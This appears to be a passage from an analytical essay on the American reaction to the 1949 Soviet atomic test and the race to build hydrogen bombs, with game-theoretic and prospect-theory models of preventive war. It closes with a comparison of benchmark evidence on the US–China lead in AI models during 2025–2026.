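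Compression solved the main problem of the older design. Closely packed nuclei fuse faster and the fuel keeps more of its heat, so much more of the fuel burns before the explosion scatters it. The designers could also ignite a very large amount of fusion fuel with a fairly small fission bomb. This two-stage arrangement became known as the Teller–Ulam design, and all modern hydrogen bombs use it.

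The crash programme contributed to this result, though not in the way its advocates had expected. According to York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for George, a test in May 1951 meant to show that a fission bomb could start fusion under ideal conditions. The laboratory had added George to its plans because of the Soviet test, and Teller later said that nobody would have had the confidence to continue without it. Another test that month, of a boosted fission bomb, was already planned before the Soviet explosion.

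| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | two-stage |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 0.5 megatons | fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s | 0.4 megatons | single-stage, with some fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | two-stage |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | two-stage |

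Mike proved the principle but was not a weapon. It used liquid deuterium, which has to be kept extremely cold, and it weighed about 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment. Bravo used lithium deuteride, a solid that needs no refrigeration, in a device that engineers could readily adapt for an aircraft. King was a very large fission bomb that Hans Bethe had originally proposed as a substitute for the Super, and it became a reserve in case the Super failed.

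### Why the August 1953 bomb was different

In August 1953, only nine months after Mike, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its government announced as a hydrogen bomb. Its designers called it the *Sloika*, after a layered pastry. Layers of uranium and lithium deuteride surrounded a core of uranium-235 in a sphere, and ordinary explosives around the outside compressed everything at once. When the core exploded, the fusion fuel began to burn and gave off fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium. About 80 per cent of the energy came from fission and the rest from fusion.

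American scientists refused to call it a true hydrogen bomb because of how it compressed its fuel, not because of that proportion. Wellerstein and Geist point out that Mike had the same proportion, because it too ended with the fission of a large amount of uranium. A layered bomb uses ordinary explosives, which are too weak to compress a large mass enough, so its size is limited. The largest sphere that a Soviet bomber could carry was about 1.5 metres across, and the designers found that a bomb of that size could hardly exceed one megaton without large amounts of expensive tritium. A two-stage bomb avoids this limit by using a fission explosion to compress the fuel.

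The August test still alarmed Washington. The Soviet device weighed about 4.5 tons and was close to being a usable weapon, though accounts differ on whether an aircraft could already have dropped it. John von Neumann concluded that the American lead had shrunk from about four years to hardly more than one. The United States had about ten times as many weapons and had already tested a fission bomb with a higher yield than the Soviet device, so Ojserkis's suggestion that the Soviet Union may briefly have neared parity in nuclear weapons is hard to accept.

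Von Neumann was comparing two different kinds of bomb. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage weapon three years after Mike and almost 21 months after Bravo. Its designers spent much of that time trying to make the layered bomb bigger. In January 1954 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov, sketched a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a layered bomb at the other. From this, Wellerstein and Geist infer that the Soviets reached the two-stage design by asking what could compress a layered bomb better than ordinary explosives.

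On one reading of the Soviet documents, espionage contributed little to either weapon. Most of what Klaus Fuchs had passed on concerned the cylinder that failed. In 1952 Teller argued that Fuchs might have helped more, because Fuchs had worked with von Neumann on an early idea for compressing fuel with radiation. Bethe disagreed, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that he rejected the popular story that Fuchs gave the Soviets useful secrets and only Teller's determination kept the United States ahead. The Soviet records support Bethe. Even after the Soviets had their own two-stage bomb, they were not sure that the American ones worked the same way.

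### If the United States had waited

York used this sequence of tests to ask what would have happened if Truman had followed the GAC's advice. He assumed that the United States would have given up the Super but continued with boosters and larger fission bombs, and that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint.

The Soviet layered bomb would still have exploded in August 1953. By then the United States would have had its half-megaton fission bomb, so a single bomb from either country could have done roughly the same damage. American aircraft would have collected the debris and found evidence of fusion, and York thought Washington would have responded with a crash programme.

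The actual programme took 33 months from Truman's order to Mike. The same interval counted from August 1953 ends in the spring of 1956, and York gives April. He thought the work would probably have gone faster, because electronic computers had improved greatly since 1950, the booster test would have provided data on fusion, and the programme would have had wider support. He therefore estimated that an American test would have taken place between September 1955 and April 1956.

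York compared this range with two possible dates for the Soviet two-stage bomb. In the "worst plausible" case, the Soviets would still have tested it in November 1955, as they did, and the United States would have been between two months ahead and five months behind. In the case he thought most probable, the Soviet test would have come in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from the Mike test that a much bigger bomb was possible, or had its fallout to analyse. The United States would then have kept a clear lead.

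He argued that a few months either way would not have mattered, because going from a first test to a large number of weapons usually takes several years and the United States had more capacity to produce them. It would also have had its large stock of fission bombs throughout.

York was writing in the 1970s, before the Soviet records opened, and those records weaken his most probable case. Mike did spur the Soviet leadership. On 2 December 1952 Beria told the head of the atomic project that every effort must go into completing the layered bomb. But Soviet physicists were already working on that bomb, and the work seems to have led them to the two-stage idea without help from American fallout. A Soviet test in 1955 was therefore more likely than York thought. The Soviets also had a layered bomb with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons ready to test in August 1955, and they put it aside only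 because the two-stage design was better.

York's estimate for the American side is also uncertain, because it depends on when somebody would have had the right idea. Teller and Ulam had it while preparing a test that a government following the GAC's advice might not have held. If the idea had taken a year longer than York allowed, the United States would have been about 17 months behind instead of five.

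Even so, York's conclusion about the military balance holds. The Soviet Union had about 200 weapons of all kinds in 1955, and the United States would still have had well over a thousand fission bombs. The extra production of fissile material would have gone ahead, with reactors free to make plutonium instead of tritium. But York did not address the Joint Chiefs' fear of how Americans and their allies would react to a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb, and seventeen months of that would have been politically very difficult for any president.

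### Would Stalin have held back?

York also considered a better outcome, in which neither country built the Super for years and Eisenhower and Khrushchev then agreed to limit it. He thought the odds of this were well below even, but that the chance was worth some risk.

The Soviet evidence makes the effect of Truman's announcement look smaller still, because Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb had already begun. In October 1945, days after a British newspaper reported that a bomb 100 times more powerful was possible, Beria told a Soviet physicist to ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about it. PBS dates Fuchs's detailed description of the Super to March 1948, and Igor Tamm's recruitment of Sakharov to study fusion to that June. By 1949 Soviet physicists had written down both the layered design and the use of lithium deuteride.

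Sakharov, later the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, argued in his memoirs that American restraint would have changed nothing, because Stalin and Beria would have taken it for a trick or stupidity and gone ahead anyway. He knew the programme and its leaders, though he took no part in Stalin's decisions. He may also have had a reason to see his own work as unavoidable. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* describes his lifelong conviction that this work was necessary for his country and the world. But his judgement fits the dates, and nothing in the Soviet record suggests that Stalin considered restraint.

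If Sakharov was right, the GAC's majority was wrong to hope that an American example would limit the arms race. York's calculation still holds, because he had already assumed that the Soviets would go ahead. It also suggests what might have happened under the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. The Soviets would probably have broken it, the United States would have detected the test of August 1953, and an American programme would have started about three and a half years later than it did.

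### The Soviet bomb and the Korean War

Burr's view that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion is hard to reconcile with the dates Holloway gives, which suggest that China mattered more.

On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, that he was not ready and should not attack. On 30 January 1950, the day before Truman's announcement about the hydrogen bomb, Stalin let Kim know that he was now willing to help. When Kim visited Moscow that spring, Stalin explained that the Chinese communists, who had won their civil war, could now give more attention to Korea.

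Stalin already had the bomb when he refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. By the time he changed his mind, the Soviet Union had acquired enough plutonium for two more bombs, which cannot have altered the military balance much. The bomb may have made him more confident in general, but on this evidence he would probably have refused again if the communists had not won in China.

The Soviet bomb probably influenced the Chinese decision to enter the Korean War in the autumn of 1950. Chinese leaders who opposed entry feared an American atomic attack. Those in favour replied that the alliance with the Soviet Union, which now had the bomb, would deter one. Stalin encouraged them by telling Mao that the United States was not ready for a big war.

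The United States never used atomic weapons in Korea, mostly because Pentagon and State Department studies found few good targets there, attacks on Chinese territory would have widened the war, and the European allies strongly opposed using them. In April 1951 Truman sent atomic bombs to Guam, the first to leave the United States since 1945, in case the Soviet Union joined the fighting. He brought them back after armistice talks began in July.

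### Was 1954 the year of danger?

NSC-68 had named 1954 as the year when Moscow might be tempted to strike. Some officials expected trouble earlier. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, chairman of the National Security Resources Board, told Truman that the Soviets would take complete command of the world situation by 1953, if not 1952.

By the modern estimate, the Soviet stockpile reached the size NSC-68 had projected for 1954 only about a year late. The forecast was less accurate about delivery. The bomber that could reach the whole United States was only just arriving in 1955, so a Soviet attack in 1954 would have depended on crews flying one-way missions in the Tu-4.

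Soviet leaders also showed no sign of the temptation that NSC-68 had predicted. In March 1954 Georgi Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. Eisenhower was convinced that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid war because it would endanger their hold on power. Bohlen had told Nitze something similar in 1950. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955 Eisenhower warned Soviet leaders that a major war could destroy the northern hemisphere. Holloway concludes that by then leaders on each side understood that nuclear war was unacceptable, and knew that the other side understood this too.

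Defenders of NSC-68 can reply that the danger passed because the United States had rearmed. Truman made a similar argument in January 1953, when he told a journalist that the Korean invasion was the greatest error of Stalin's career, because without it the United States would have disarmed and Stalin could have taken the European nations one by one. Nobody can rule this out, but the Soviet army did not advance in the winter of 1950–51, when the West was at its weakest in Europe because many of the best American troops were retreating in Korea and the new divisions hardly existed. If American strength held Stalin back, it was mainly the 300 or so atomic bombs that the United States already had.

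### What the crash programmes cost

The hydrogen-bomb programme put the United States three years ahead in testing a two-stage bomb, but less than two years ahead in testing one that an aircraft could carry. Much of the American advantage in number of weapons came from the separate expansion of production. Rearmament also gave Western Europe a defence it had lacked in 1950, with a joint command under the North Atlantic Treaty and an American army in Germany.

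The build-up endangered people who had no part in the decisions. Bravo was much more powerful than its designers expected, and its fallout endangered the test staff and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Ojserkis describes how, starting in November 1951, American soldiers watched atomic explosions in Nevada from measured distances, and how civilians living downwind of the test site later fell ill. In September 1954, the Soviet Union held its own exercise, with 44,000 troops near an atomic explosion.

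The most serious effect of the build-up was that it made both countries less safe. In 1950 NSC-68 estimated that about 100 atomic bombs would seriously damage the United States. In March 1954 Winston Churchill, again prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would kill several million people in London. After November 1955 the Soviet Union could build bombs of this kind too, so each Soviet bomber that got through would do far more harm. The American programme was not solely responsible for this, because even on York's estimate American restraint would have delayed the Soviet two-stage bomb by only two or three years.

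## How historians and theorists explain the American reaction

By 1955 the United States had about fourteen times as many nuclear weapons as in 1949, but it was in more danger of attack. Historians disagree about why its officials reacted to the Soviet test as they did, and for twenty-five years they relied mostly on memoirs, newspapers and interviews. Warner Schilling wrote his 1961 study of the hydrogen-bomb decision before the government had released the GAC's full report or NSC-68, which stayed secret until 1975. Once such papers were available, Rosenberg's *American Atomic Strategy and the Hydrogen Bomb Decision* (1979) could examine the decision alongside American plans for atomic war.

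Gavin (2019), in *Rethinking the Bomb*, still complains that academic historians have neglected the subject. He thinks they left mostly unchallenged an account that participants and strategists had written without the archives. He separates four histories that often diverge: what strategists thought, what officials said in public, what the armed forces planned and what presidents decided. They diverged in early 1950, when Truman announced in January that work on the hydrogen bomb would "continue" and in March secretly ordered preparations to produce it. Anyone relying on the public record would have missed the March order and taken the October 1949 increase in bomb production for a response to the Soviet test, though it had been requested before the test.

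### The Soviet test as the cause

The Soviet test explains the hydrogen-bomb decision best. Hardly anyone thought the Super was urgent before the test, but within a month of Truman announcing it, Strauss, McMahon and Lawrence were all campaigning for the Super. No other event that autumn bore so directly on fusion weapons. An essay on the decision in The New York Review of Books adds that the Americans knew they did not have "the luxury of deciding alone", because the Soviet government faced the same choice.

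The Soviet test forced the government to decide about the Super, but it did not settle the outcome. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* recounts that the GAC and most of the AEC commissioners remained opposed. Truman himself long doubted that the Soviets had a working bomb.

The test explains rearmament less well. In the ten months between the explosion and the invasion of South Korea, the administration's planned military budget fell slightly, and the large increases came only after the invasion. After the first increase in bomb production, the next two also came during the Korean War. Njolstad dates the second to October 1950, a week after Truman approved NSC-68's conclusions, and the third to January 1952, when Truman called for 50 per cent more plutonium and 150 per cent more uranium-235.

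The papers of Paul Nitze, who ran the drafting of NSC-68, also give the test a limited role. In February 1950 he thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn, when he already knew about the test. In a study quoted in his biography, he listed the bomb first among the reasons Moscow had become so confident, but he also cited the recovery of Soviet industry to its prewar level, tighter control of Eastern Europe and the Communist Party's higher standing among Russians.

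### Officials who already wanted more

Another explanation is that the test gave an opportunity to officials who had wanted more weapons and money for years. If so, their proposals should be much the same before and after the test, and many of them are. Teller was still promoting the 1946 design for the Super, and since at least 1948 the armed services had wanted far more money than Truman allowed. Nitze had already tried and failed to get more money for the defences of friendly regional powers. He had also wanted American policy to cover the whole world, whereas Kennan concentrated on five centres of power. According to Nitze's biography, his part in the hydrogen-bomb decision emboldened him to revive these ideas in NSC-68.

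His views also outlasted the crisis. *America's Cold Warrior* describes his conviction that Americans could pay much higher taxes to protect themselves from communism, and that elections every two and four years made it harder to keep the country's military superiority. He held these views throughout his career, so he did not need a Soviet bomb to reach them.

Some proposals did change, however. The target date of 1954 came from a projection of the Soviet bomb stockpile, so nobody could have proposed it on those grounds before the test. Lawrence had taken little interest in the Super until October 1949. In January 1950 Nitze still leaned towards using atomic weapons only in retaliation.

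The main weakness of this explanation is that the test did not give these officials what they wanted. By June 1950 they could point to the Soviet bomb, a finished report and the signatures of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs, but they had no large budget. Nitze said in 1953 that he had meant NSC-68 to start a political campaign for military spending, and the Korean War made the campaign unnecessary. His group's work mattered because it gave the government a ready programme when the war came.

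### China and politics at home

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, and Mao proclaimed the People's Republic of China eight days later, so their effects on American opinion are hard to separate. But the Soviet bomb mainly raised questions about atomic weapons and the defence of Europe and the United States. The communist victory in China turned attention to the rest of Asia, and the places where Nitze expected Soviet pressure in 1950 included Indochina and Korea.

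Truman's opponents blamed him for the communist victory in China, and spy cases added to the pressure. On 21 January 1950 a jury convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of perjury after he was accused of passing documents to Soviet intelligence. On 9 February Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed in a speech in Wheeling, West Virginia, that 205 communists were working in the State Department. The pressure over China and Hiss probably made it harder for Truman to refuse the Super, but McCarthy's speech cannot have influenced the decision, which Truman had made nine days earlier.

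Nitze's group drafted NSC-68 between February and April, when the accusations were most intense. Nitze's biographer reports that the drafters never mentioned domestic politics in their meetings, but thinks it was on their minds. This is plausible but hard to prove from minutes that do not mention it. The budget is better evidence, and it suggests that domestic pressure was limited. Before Korea, even the members of Congress who wanted a stronger defence proposed only small increases. It was evidently easier to accuse the administration of weakness than to vote for the taxes a stronger defence required.

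China had its largest effect later, when its entry into the Korean War hastened the build-up.

### Services and laboratories

Some historians see the build-up as the result of competition among the armed services and weapons laboratories, which stood to gain from an arms race. Njolstad provides some support for this view. After 1949 war planners gave the Strategic Air Command a new task, code-named Romeo, of using smaller atomic bombs against Soviet troops advancing on Western Europe. He attributes this partly to the new smaller bombs, partly to fear of the Soviet army and partly to rivalry between the services. By fiscal year 1952 nuclear forces accounted for 3 per cent of American national output, a share they never exceeded during the rest of the Cold War.

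But the armed services were slow to take advantage. In early 1950 Nitze's group had to persuade the officers to ask for more than a modest increase, and General Bradley had said the Super had little value beyond its psychological effect. The leading scientists were also divided, with Lawrence supporting the crash programme and Oppenheimer opposing it.

Rivalry between institutions explains what the money bought better than it explains why the government spent it. The Air Force got bombers and the Army got atomic artillery, but neither had been able to break Truman's budget ceiling before the Korean War.

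### Why a declining state might attack

These explanations treat the American government as a collection of people and agencies with different aims, whereas many theorists of war start from a single state that weighs its choices against a rival. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why such states fight when they could agree beforehand to the terms they would reach after fighting and avoid the destruction. One of his answers, which he calls a commitment problem, is that a rival that is gaining strength cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger.

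A simplified version has two periods, now and later. In each, the two states dispute something worth 1. They can divide it peacefully or go to war, and the winner of a war now takes everything in both periods. The declining state has a chance p1 of winning a war now and a smaller chance p2 of winning one later. War costs the declining state c_D and the rising state c_R, in the same units. On average, a war now gives the declining state

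2·p1 − c_D.

If it waits, the rising state can buy peace in the first period by conceding everything, which is worth 1. It cannot concede more than that. In the second period the rising state is stronger, and it will fight rather than accept less than a war would give it, which is (1 − p2) − c_R. The most that the declining state can expect is whatever remains, p2 + c_R. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 + c_R, and the declining state attacks if

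2·p1 − p2 − 1 > c_D + c_R.

An attack is worthwhile only if the two sides' combined war costs are less than the left side. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate the real chances in 1950.

| Chance of winning now (p1) | Chance of winning later (p2) | Limit on combined war costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | attacks if the costs are below 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | never attacks |
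| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | never attacks |

In the first row, both states would be better off if they agreed to give the declining state 0.9 of the prize in each period. But both know in advance that in the second period the rising state could demand about half and get it. In the second row, the declining state has too little to gain from a war now, because the rising state can offer it the whole prize for one period.

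Fearon concludes from this that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack. Many accounts of preventive war miss this. He applies the argument to Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. He does not think this alone produced the war, but argues that it made Berlin more willing to risk one. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over things that would themselves shift the balance of power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis.

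Part of NSC-68 fits Fearon's description closely. Its drafters feared a bad peace, in which nobody believed American threats and the United States had to accept one small loss after another. They also feared a surprise attack in 1954, a more traditional concern that Fearon sets aside. Soviet secrecy about the test also makes sense in his terms, since a rising state has good reason to keep a declining one from learning how quickly the balance is shifting.

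The simplified model also shows how advocates of preventive war and their critics reached different conclusions by making different assumptions about p1 and the costs of war. General Anderson, who thought he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week, in effect put p1 close to 1 and the costs close to zero. But the Harmon report had found, as Holloway notes, that atomic attacks on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and planners expected to lose most of Western Europe at the start of a war, which meant a lower p1 and very high costs. A government that believed its planners had no reason to attack, even if it expected to grow weaker.

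This result depends heavily on the length of the future that leaders consider. In Fearon's own model the periods go on for ever and the rising state sets the terms. If each period counts for 90 per cent of the one before, a state whose chances of winning fall from 0.6 to 0.5 would attack if its own war costs were less than about half the value of holding the prize for ever. In the two-period version it never attacks, because one period of concessions makes up half of that future, compared with a tenth of the endless one. Nobody can say how far ahead Truman's advisers were looking, so the model cannot show by itself that their caution was rational.

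Fearon's model also takes the balance of power as given, but the United States could change it. In the third row of the table, rearmament raises the chance of winning later from 0.5 to 0.8, which lowers the limit from 0.3 to zero and removes any reason to attack. Rearmament was expensive, but it was a substitute for war. Fearon notes that the declining state would not need to attack if it could commit itself to fight later instead of giving way, because its bargaining position would then not decline. The divisions that Truman sent to Germany served partly as such a commitment, since a Soviet advance would have met American troops at once.

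He also describes how a rising state could avoid attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. International control of atomic energy would have done something similar, but Stalin was unwilling to give up the bomb, and American planners made no threat that might have persuaded him to.

The largest gap in Fearon's model is that it leaves out disagreement about motives. He assumes that each side understands the other perfectly, but Nitze, Kennan and Bohlen argued for months about what Soviet leaders wanted, and much of the case for rearmament depended on the answer. Fearon treats such uncertainty as a separate cause of war.

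### Superiority seen as a loss

By June 1950 the American position in bombs and bombers was stronger than at any time during the monopoly, yet many officials thought their country was in decline. Prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options, may explain why. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) summarises experiments in which people judged outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not by their final position. Losses affect people more than gains of the same size, and each further loss hurts a little less than the one before. People facing a certain loss therefore often prefer to gamble on avoiding it, even at the risk of losing more.

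As another example, suppose a government can keep a safe position worth 60 or take a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of 100 and a 60 per cent chance of 30. The gamble is worth 58 on average, slightly less than the safe position. Let the value of a gain or loss be its size raised to the power 0.88, with a minus sign for losses, and leave the probabilities unchanged.

| Reference point | Value of the safe 60 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
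|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −(40^0.88) = −25.7 | −(0.6 × 70^0.88) = −25.2 | gamble |
| 30 | 30^0.88 = 19.9 | 0.4 × 70^0.88 = 16.8 | safe position |

The options are identical in both rows. Someone used to 100 sees the safe position as a certain loss of 40 and takes the gamble, while someone used to 30 sees it as a certain gain of 30 and keeps it. Counting losses more heavily than gains would not change the first row, because both options there involve only losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's full theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they deserve, which would strengthen the contrast between the rows.

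If 100 stands for the monopoly and 60 for a large lead over a rival with a few bombs, the theory matches much of what people wrote after the test. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes how Strauss, the Joint Chiefs and the other advocates of the Super feared that the United States would become a second-class power. They seem to have been comparing their position with the monopoly, or with the four more years of it that the CIA had led them to expect. Nobody in the debate compared the American position in 1950 with that of 1947, when the country had thirteen bombs.

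But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Officials who want money describe the situation as a loss because that persuades people, and Acheson admitted that NSC-68 used strong language on purpose. A person could also dread a Soviet hydrogen bomb for Fearon's reasons, out of concern about future bargaining rather than attachment to the past. The theory suggests that people who had expected the test should have taken it more calmly. Many atomic scientists did, but Strauss, who had worried about a Soviet bomb since 1947, was among the most alarmed.

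The analyst also has to choose the reference point, usually after seeing what people did. Tversky and Kahneman concede that there is "no formal theory of framing", meaning no rule predicts which reference point people will adopt. Their evidence comes from individuals choosing between sums of money. One test found the inconsistencies the theory describes among 156 money managers, so experts are not immune to them. But a president's decision passes through committees, staff papers and arguments, which might correct these inconsistencies or reinforce them.

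In any case, the effect in the table is small. If the chance of winning the gamble drops from 40 to 38 per cent, or if the bad outcome is 0 instead of 30, the safe position becomes preferable even for someone judging from 100. Prospect theory can explain why officials would take a close gamble they would otherwise refuse, but it does not predict that they would start a war they expected to cost them Western Europe.

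### Rearming without attacking

Some officers wanted a preventive war, the clearest gamble on regaining the monopoly, but Truman and Eisenhower both refused it and chose rearmament, which was safer in the short run. Fearon's logic explains this choice fairly well once it allows for building up arms. Prospect theory mostly helps to explain why a country with such a large lead felt it had to act.

Explaining why a war did not happen is much harder than explaining why one did. In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, Gavin calls explaining the absence of nuclear war since 1945 "a methodological nightmare", and the same difficulty arises here. In 1950 weak ground forces, fearful allies, moral objections and doubts about the bombing all weighed against an attack, so historians cannot attribute the outcome to any one of them. To separate their effects, historians would need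 a moment when some of these reasons had disappeared and the others remained. Even 1954 does not meet that test, because the danger from Soviet bombs had grown while the obstacles in Europe had shrunk.

The longer record suggests the reaction of 1949–50 was more than a passing panic. Gavin finds that for about fifteen years after losing the monopoly, the United States worked hard to have far more deliverable nuclear weapons than anyone else, and kept looking for an edge in quality after that. This contradicts an influential theory that a country needs only a modest force able to survive an attack and gains nothing from having more weapons than its enemy. In his view, American leaders wanted to avoid being vulnerable and to keep their freedom of action.

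American presidents seem to have had less faith in superiority when they might have had to use it. According to the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that the United States could dominate one or that trying to would be safe. The paper was written to oppose current American nuclear plans, and its reading of history supports that case. But it is consistent with Truman's conduct during the Korean War, when he sent atomic bombs to Guam and then brought them home unused.

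Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, concludes from archival records that Soviet officials, like American ones, mostly refused to accept that their country would remain open to devastating attack, and kept trying to escape that vulnerability by building more weapons or changing their strategy. The Soviet Union had no McCarthy, no congressional elections, and no Air Force and Navy competing for votes in Congress. American politics and rivalries can therefore explain the timing and shape of the American build-up, but probably not the underlying wish to get back ahead.

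## Judging the American lead in AI, 2025–2026

The United States leads China in AI, but it has no monopoly. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba offer the same kind of AI models as the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tests from May to October 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. In the 1940s American analysts had hardly any direct evidence about the Soviet bomb and misjudged its date by almost four years. Analysts today can run many Chinese models on their own computers, yet they still disagree about the size of the lead.

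### A lead counted in months

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The leading American companies keep their best models closed and sell only access to them. Many estimates of the American lead therefore compare open models with closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and calculated

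lag = that day − the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

The average lag was four months under the lenient standard of "not significantly better". Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

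Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That is between the scores of GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out five days apart in November 2025, so on the main scores Kimi was five months behind. But the scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch's lenient rule could count Kimi as level with Gemini 3 Pro and give a shorter lag. On average the open models were 8 points behind, which Epoch compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out eight and a half months apart, so four months is at the low end of what Epoch's data support.

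The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), using 70 short tasks and attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the 32-step attack. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the attack. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models it had tested through most of 2025. It warned that the result applied only to hacking and did not show whether open models would match the latest American advances.

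The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier across hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

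Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives two newer figures. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking.

| Date of estimate | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | many benchmarks | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | five fields | about 8 months |
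| May 2026 | Epoch AI | many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | CAISI | several fields | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | hacking | about 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | visual reasoning | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | hacking | 6–7 months |

How much weaker the Chinese models are depends on how fast the American ones are improving, as well as on the lag in months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that July and beat GLM-5.2, but AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the American leaders. On average it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, while the best American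 models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

### Why the same model can look close or far behind

CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

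CAISI fits these numbers to the results of many models on many tasks, then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro had a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, by contrast, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show how much the choice of test matters.

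| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME, school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench, attacks on browser software | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Scores on the mathematics and science tests are so near the maximum that a better model has little room to score higher. PortBench also differs because CAISI keeps it private, so developers cannot tune their models to it. ExploitBench is public and still shows a wide gap, so the difficulty of a test matters as well as its secrecy.

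Tuning to public tests does seem to inflate open models' scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trail by almost twice as much on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting may lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2's parameters and running the model on its own servers, and it checked the set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results.

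The newsletter Interconnects objects that PortBench and one abstract-reasoning test have a huge effect on CAISI's overall scores, and notes that Epoch's index has shown a gap of only three to seven months since early 2025. It also criticises both organisations for giving models a simple set of tools instead of the coding programs that developers train them to use, though this could affect models from either country. The objection about CAISI's tests is harder to dismiss. CAISI chose them before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to embarrass DeepSeek, but its estimate of the gap still depends on that choice.

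CAISI may also have an institutional bias. Its first report on DeepSeek cites an instruction from President Trump's AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip export rules. However, the British institute matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model on short hacking tasks, which makes a large bias in that result unlikely.

The smallest recent estimate comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that the firm found in October 2026 that the gap on LiveBench, another collection of tests, had fallen from 15 per cent earlier in the year to 3 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. This is compatible with Epoch's estimate of six to seven months on hacking, published the same month, because a percentage gap in test scores does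 not show how long a developer needs to close it.

### What a model leaves behind

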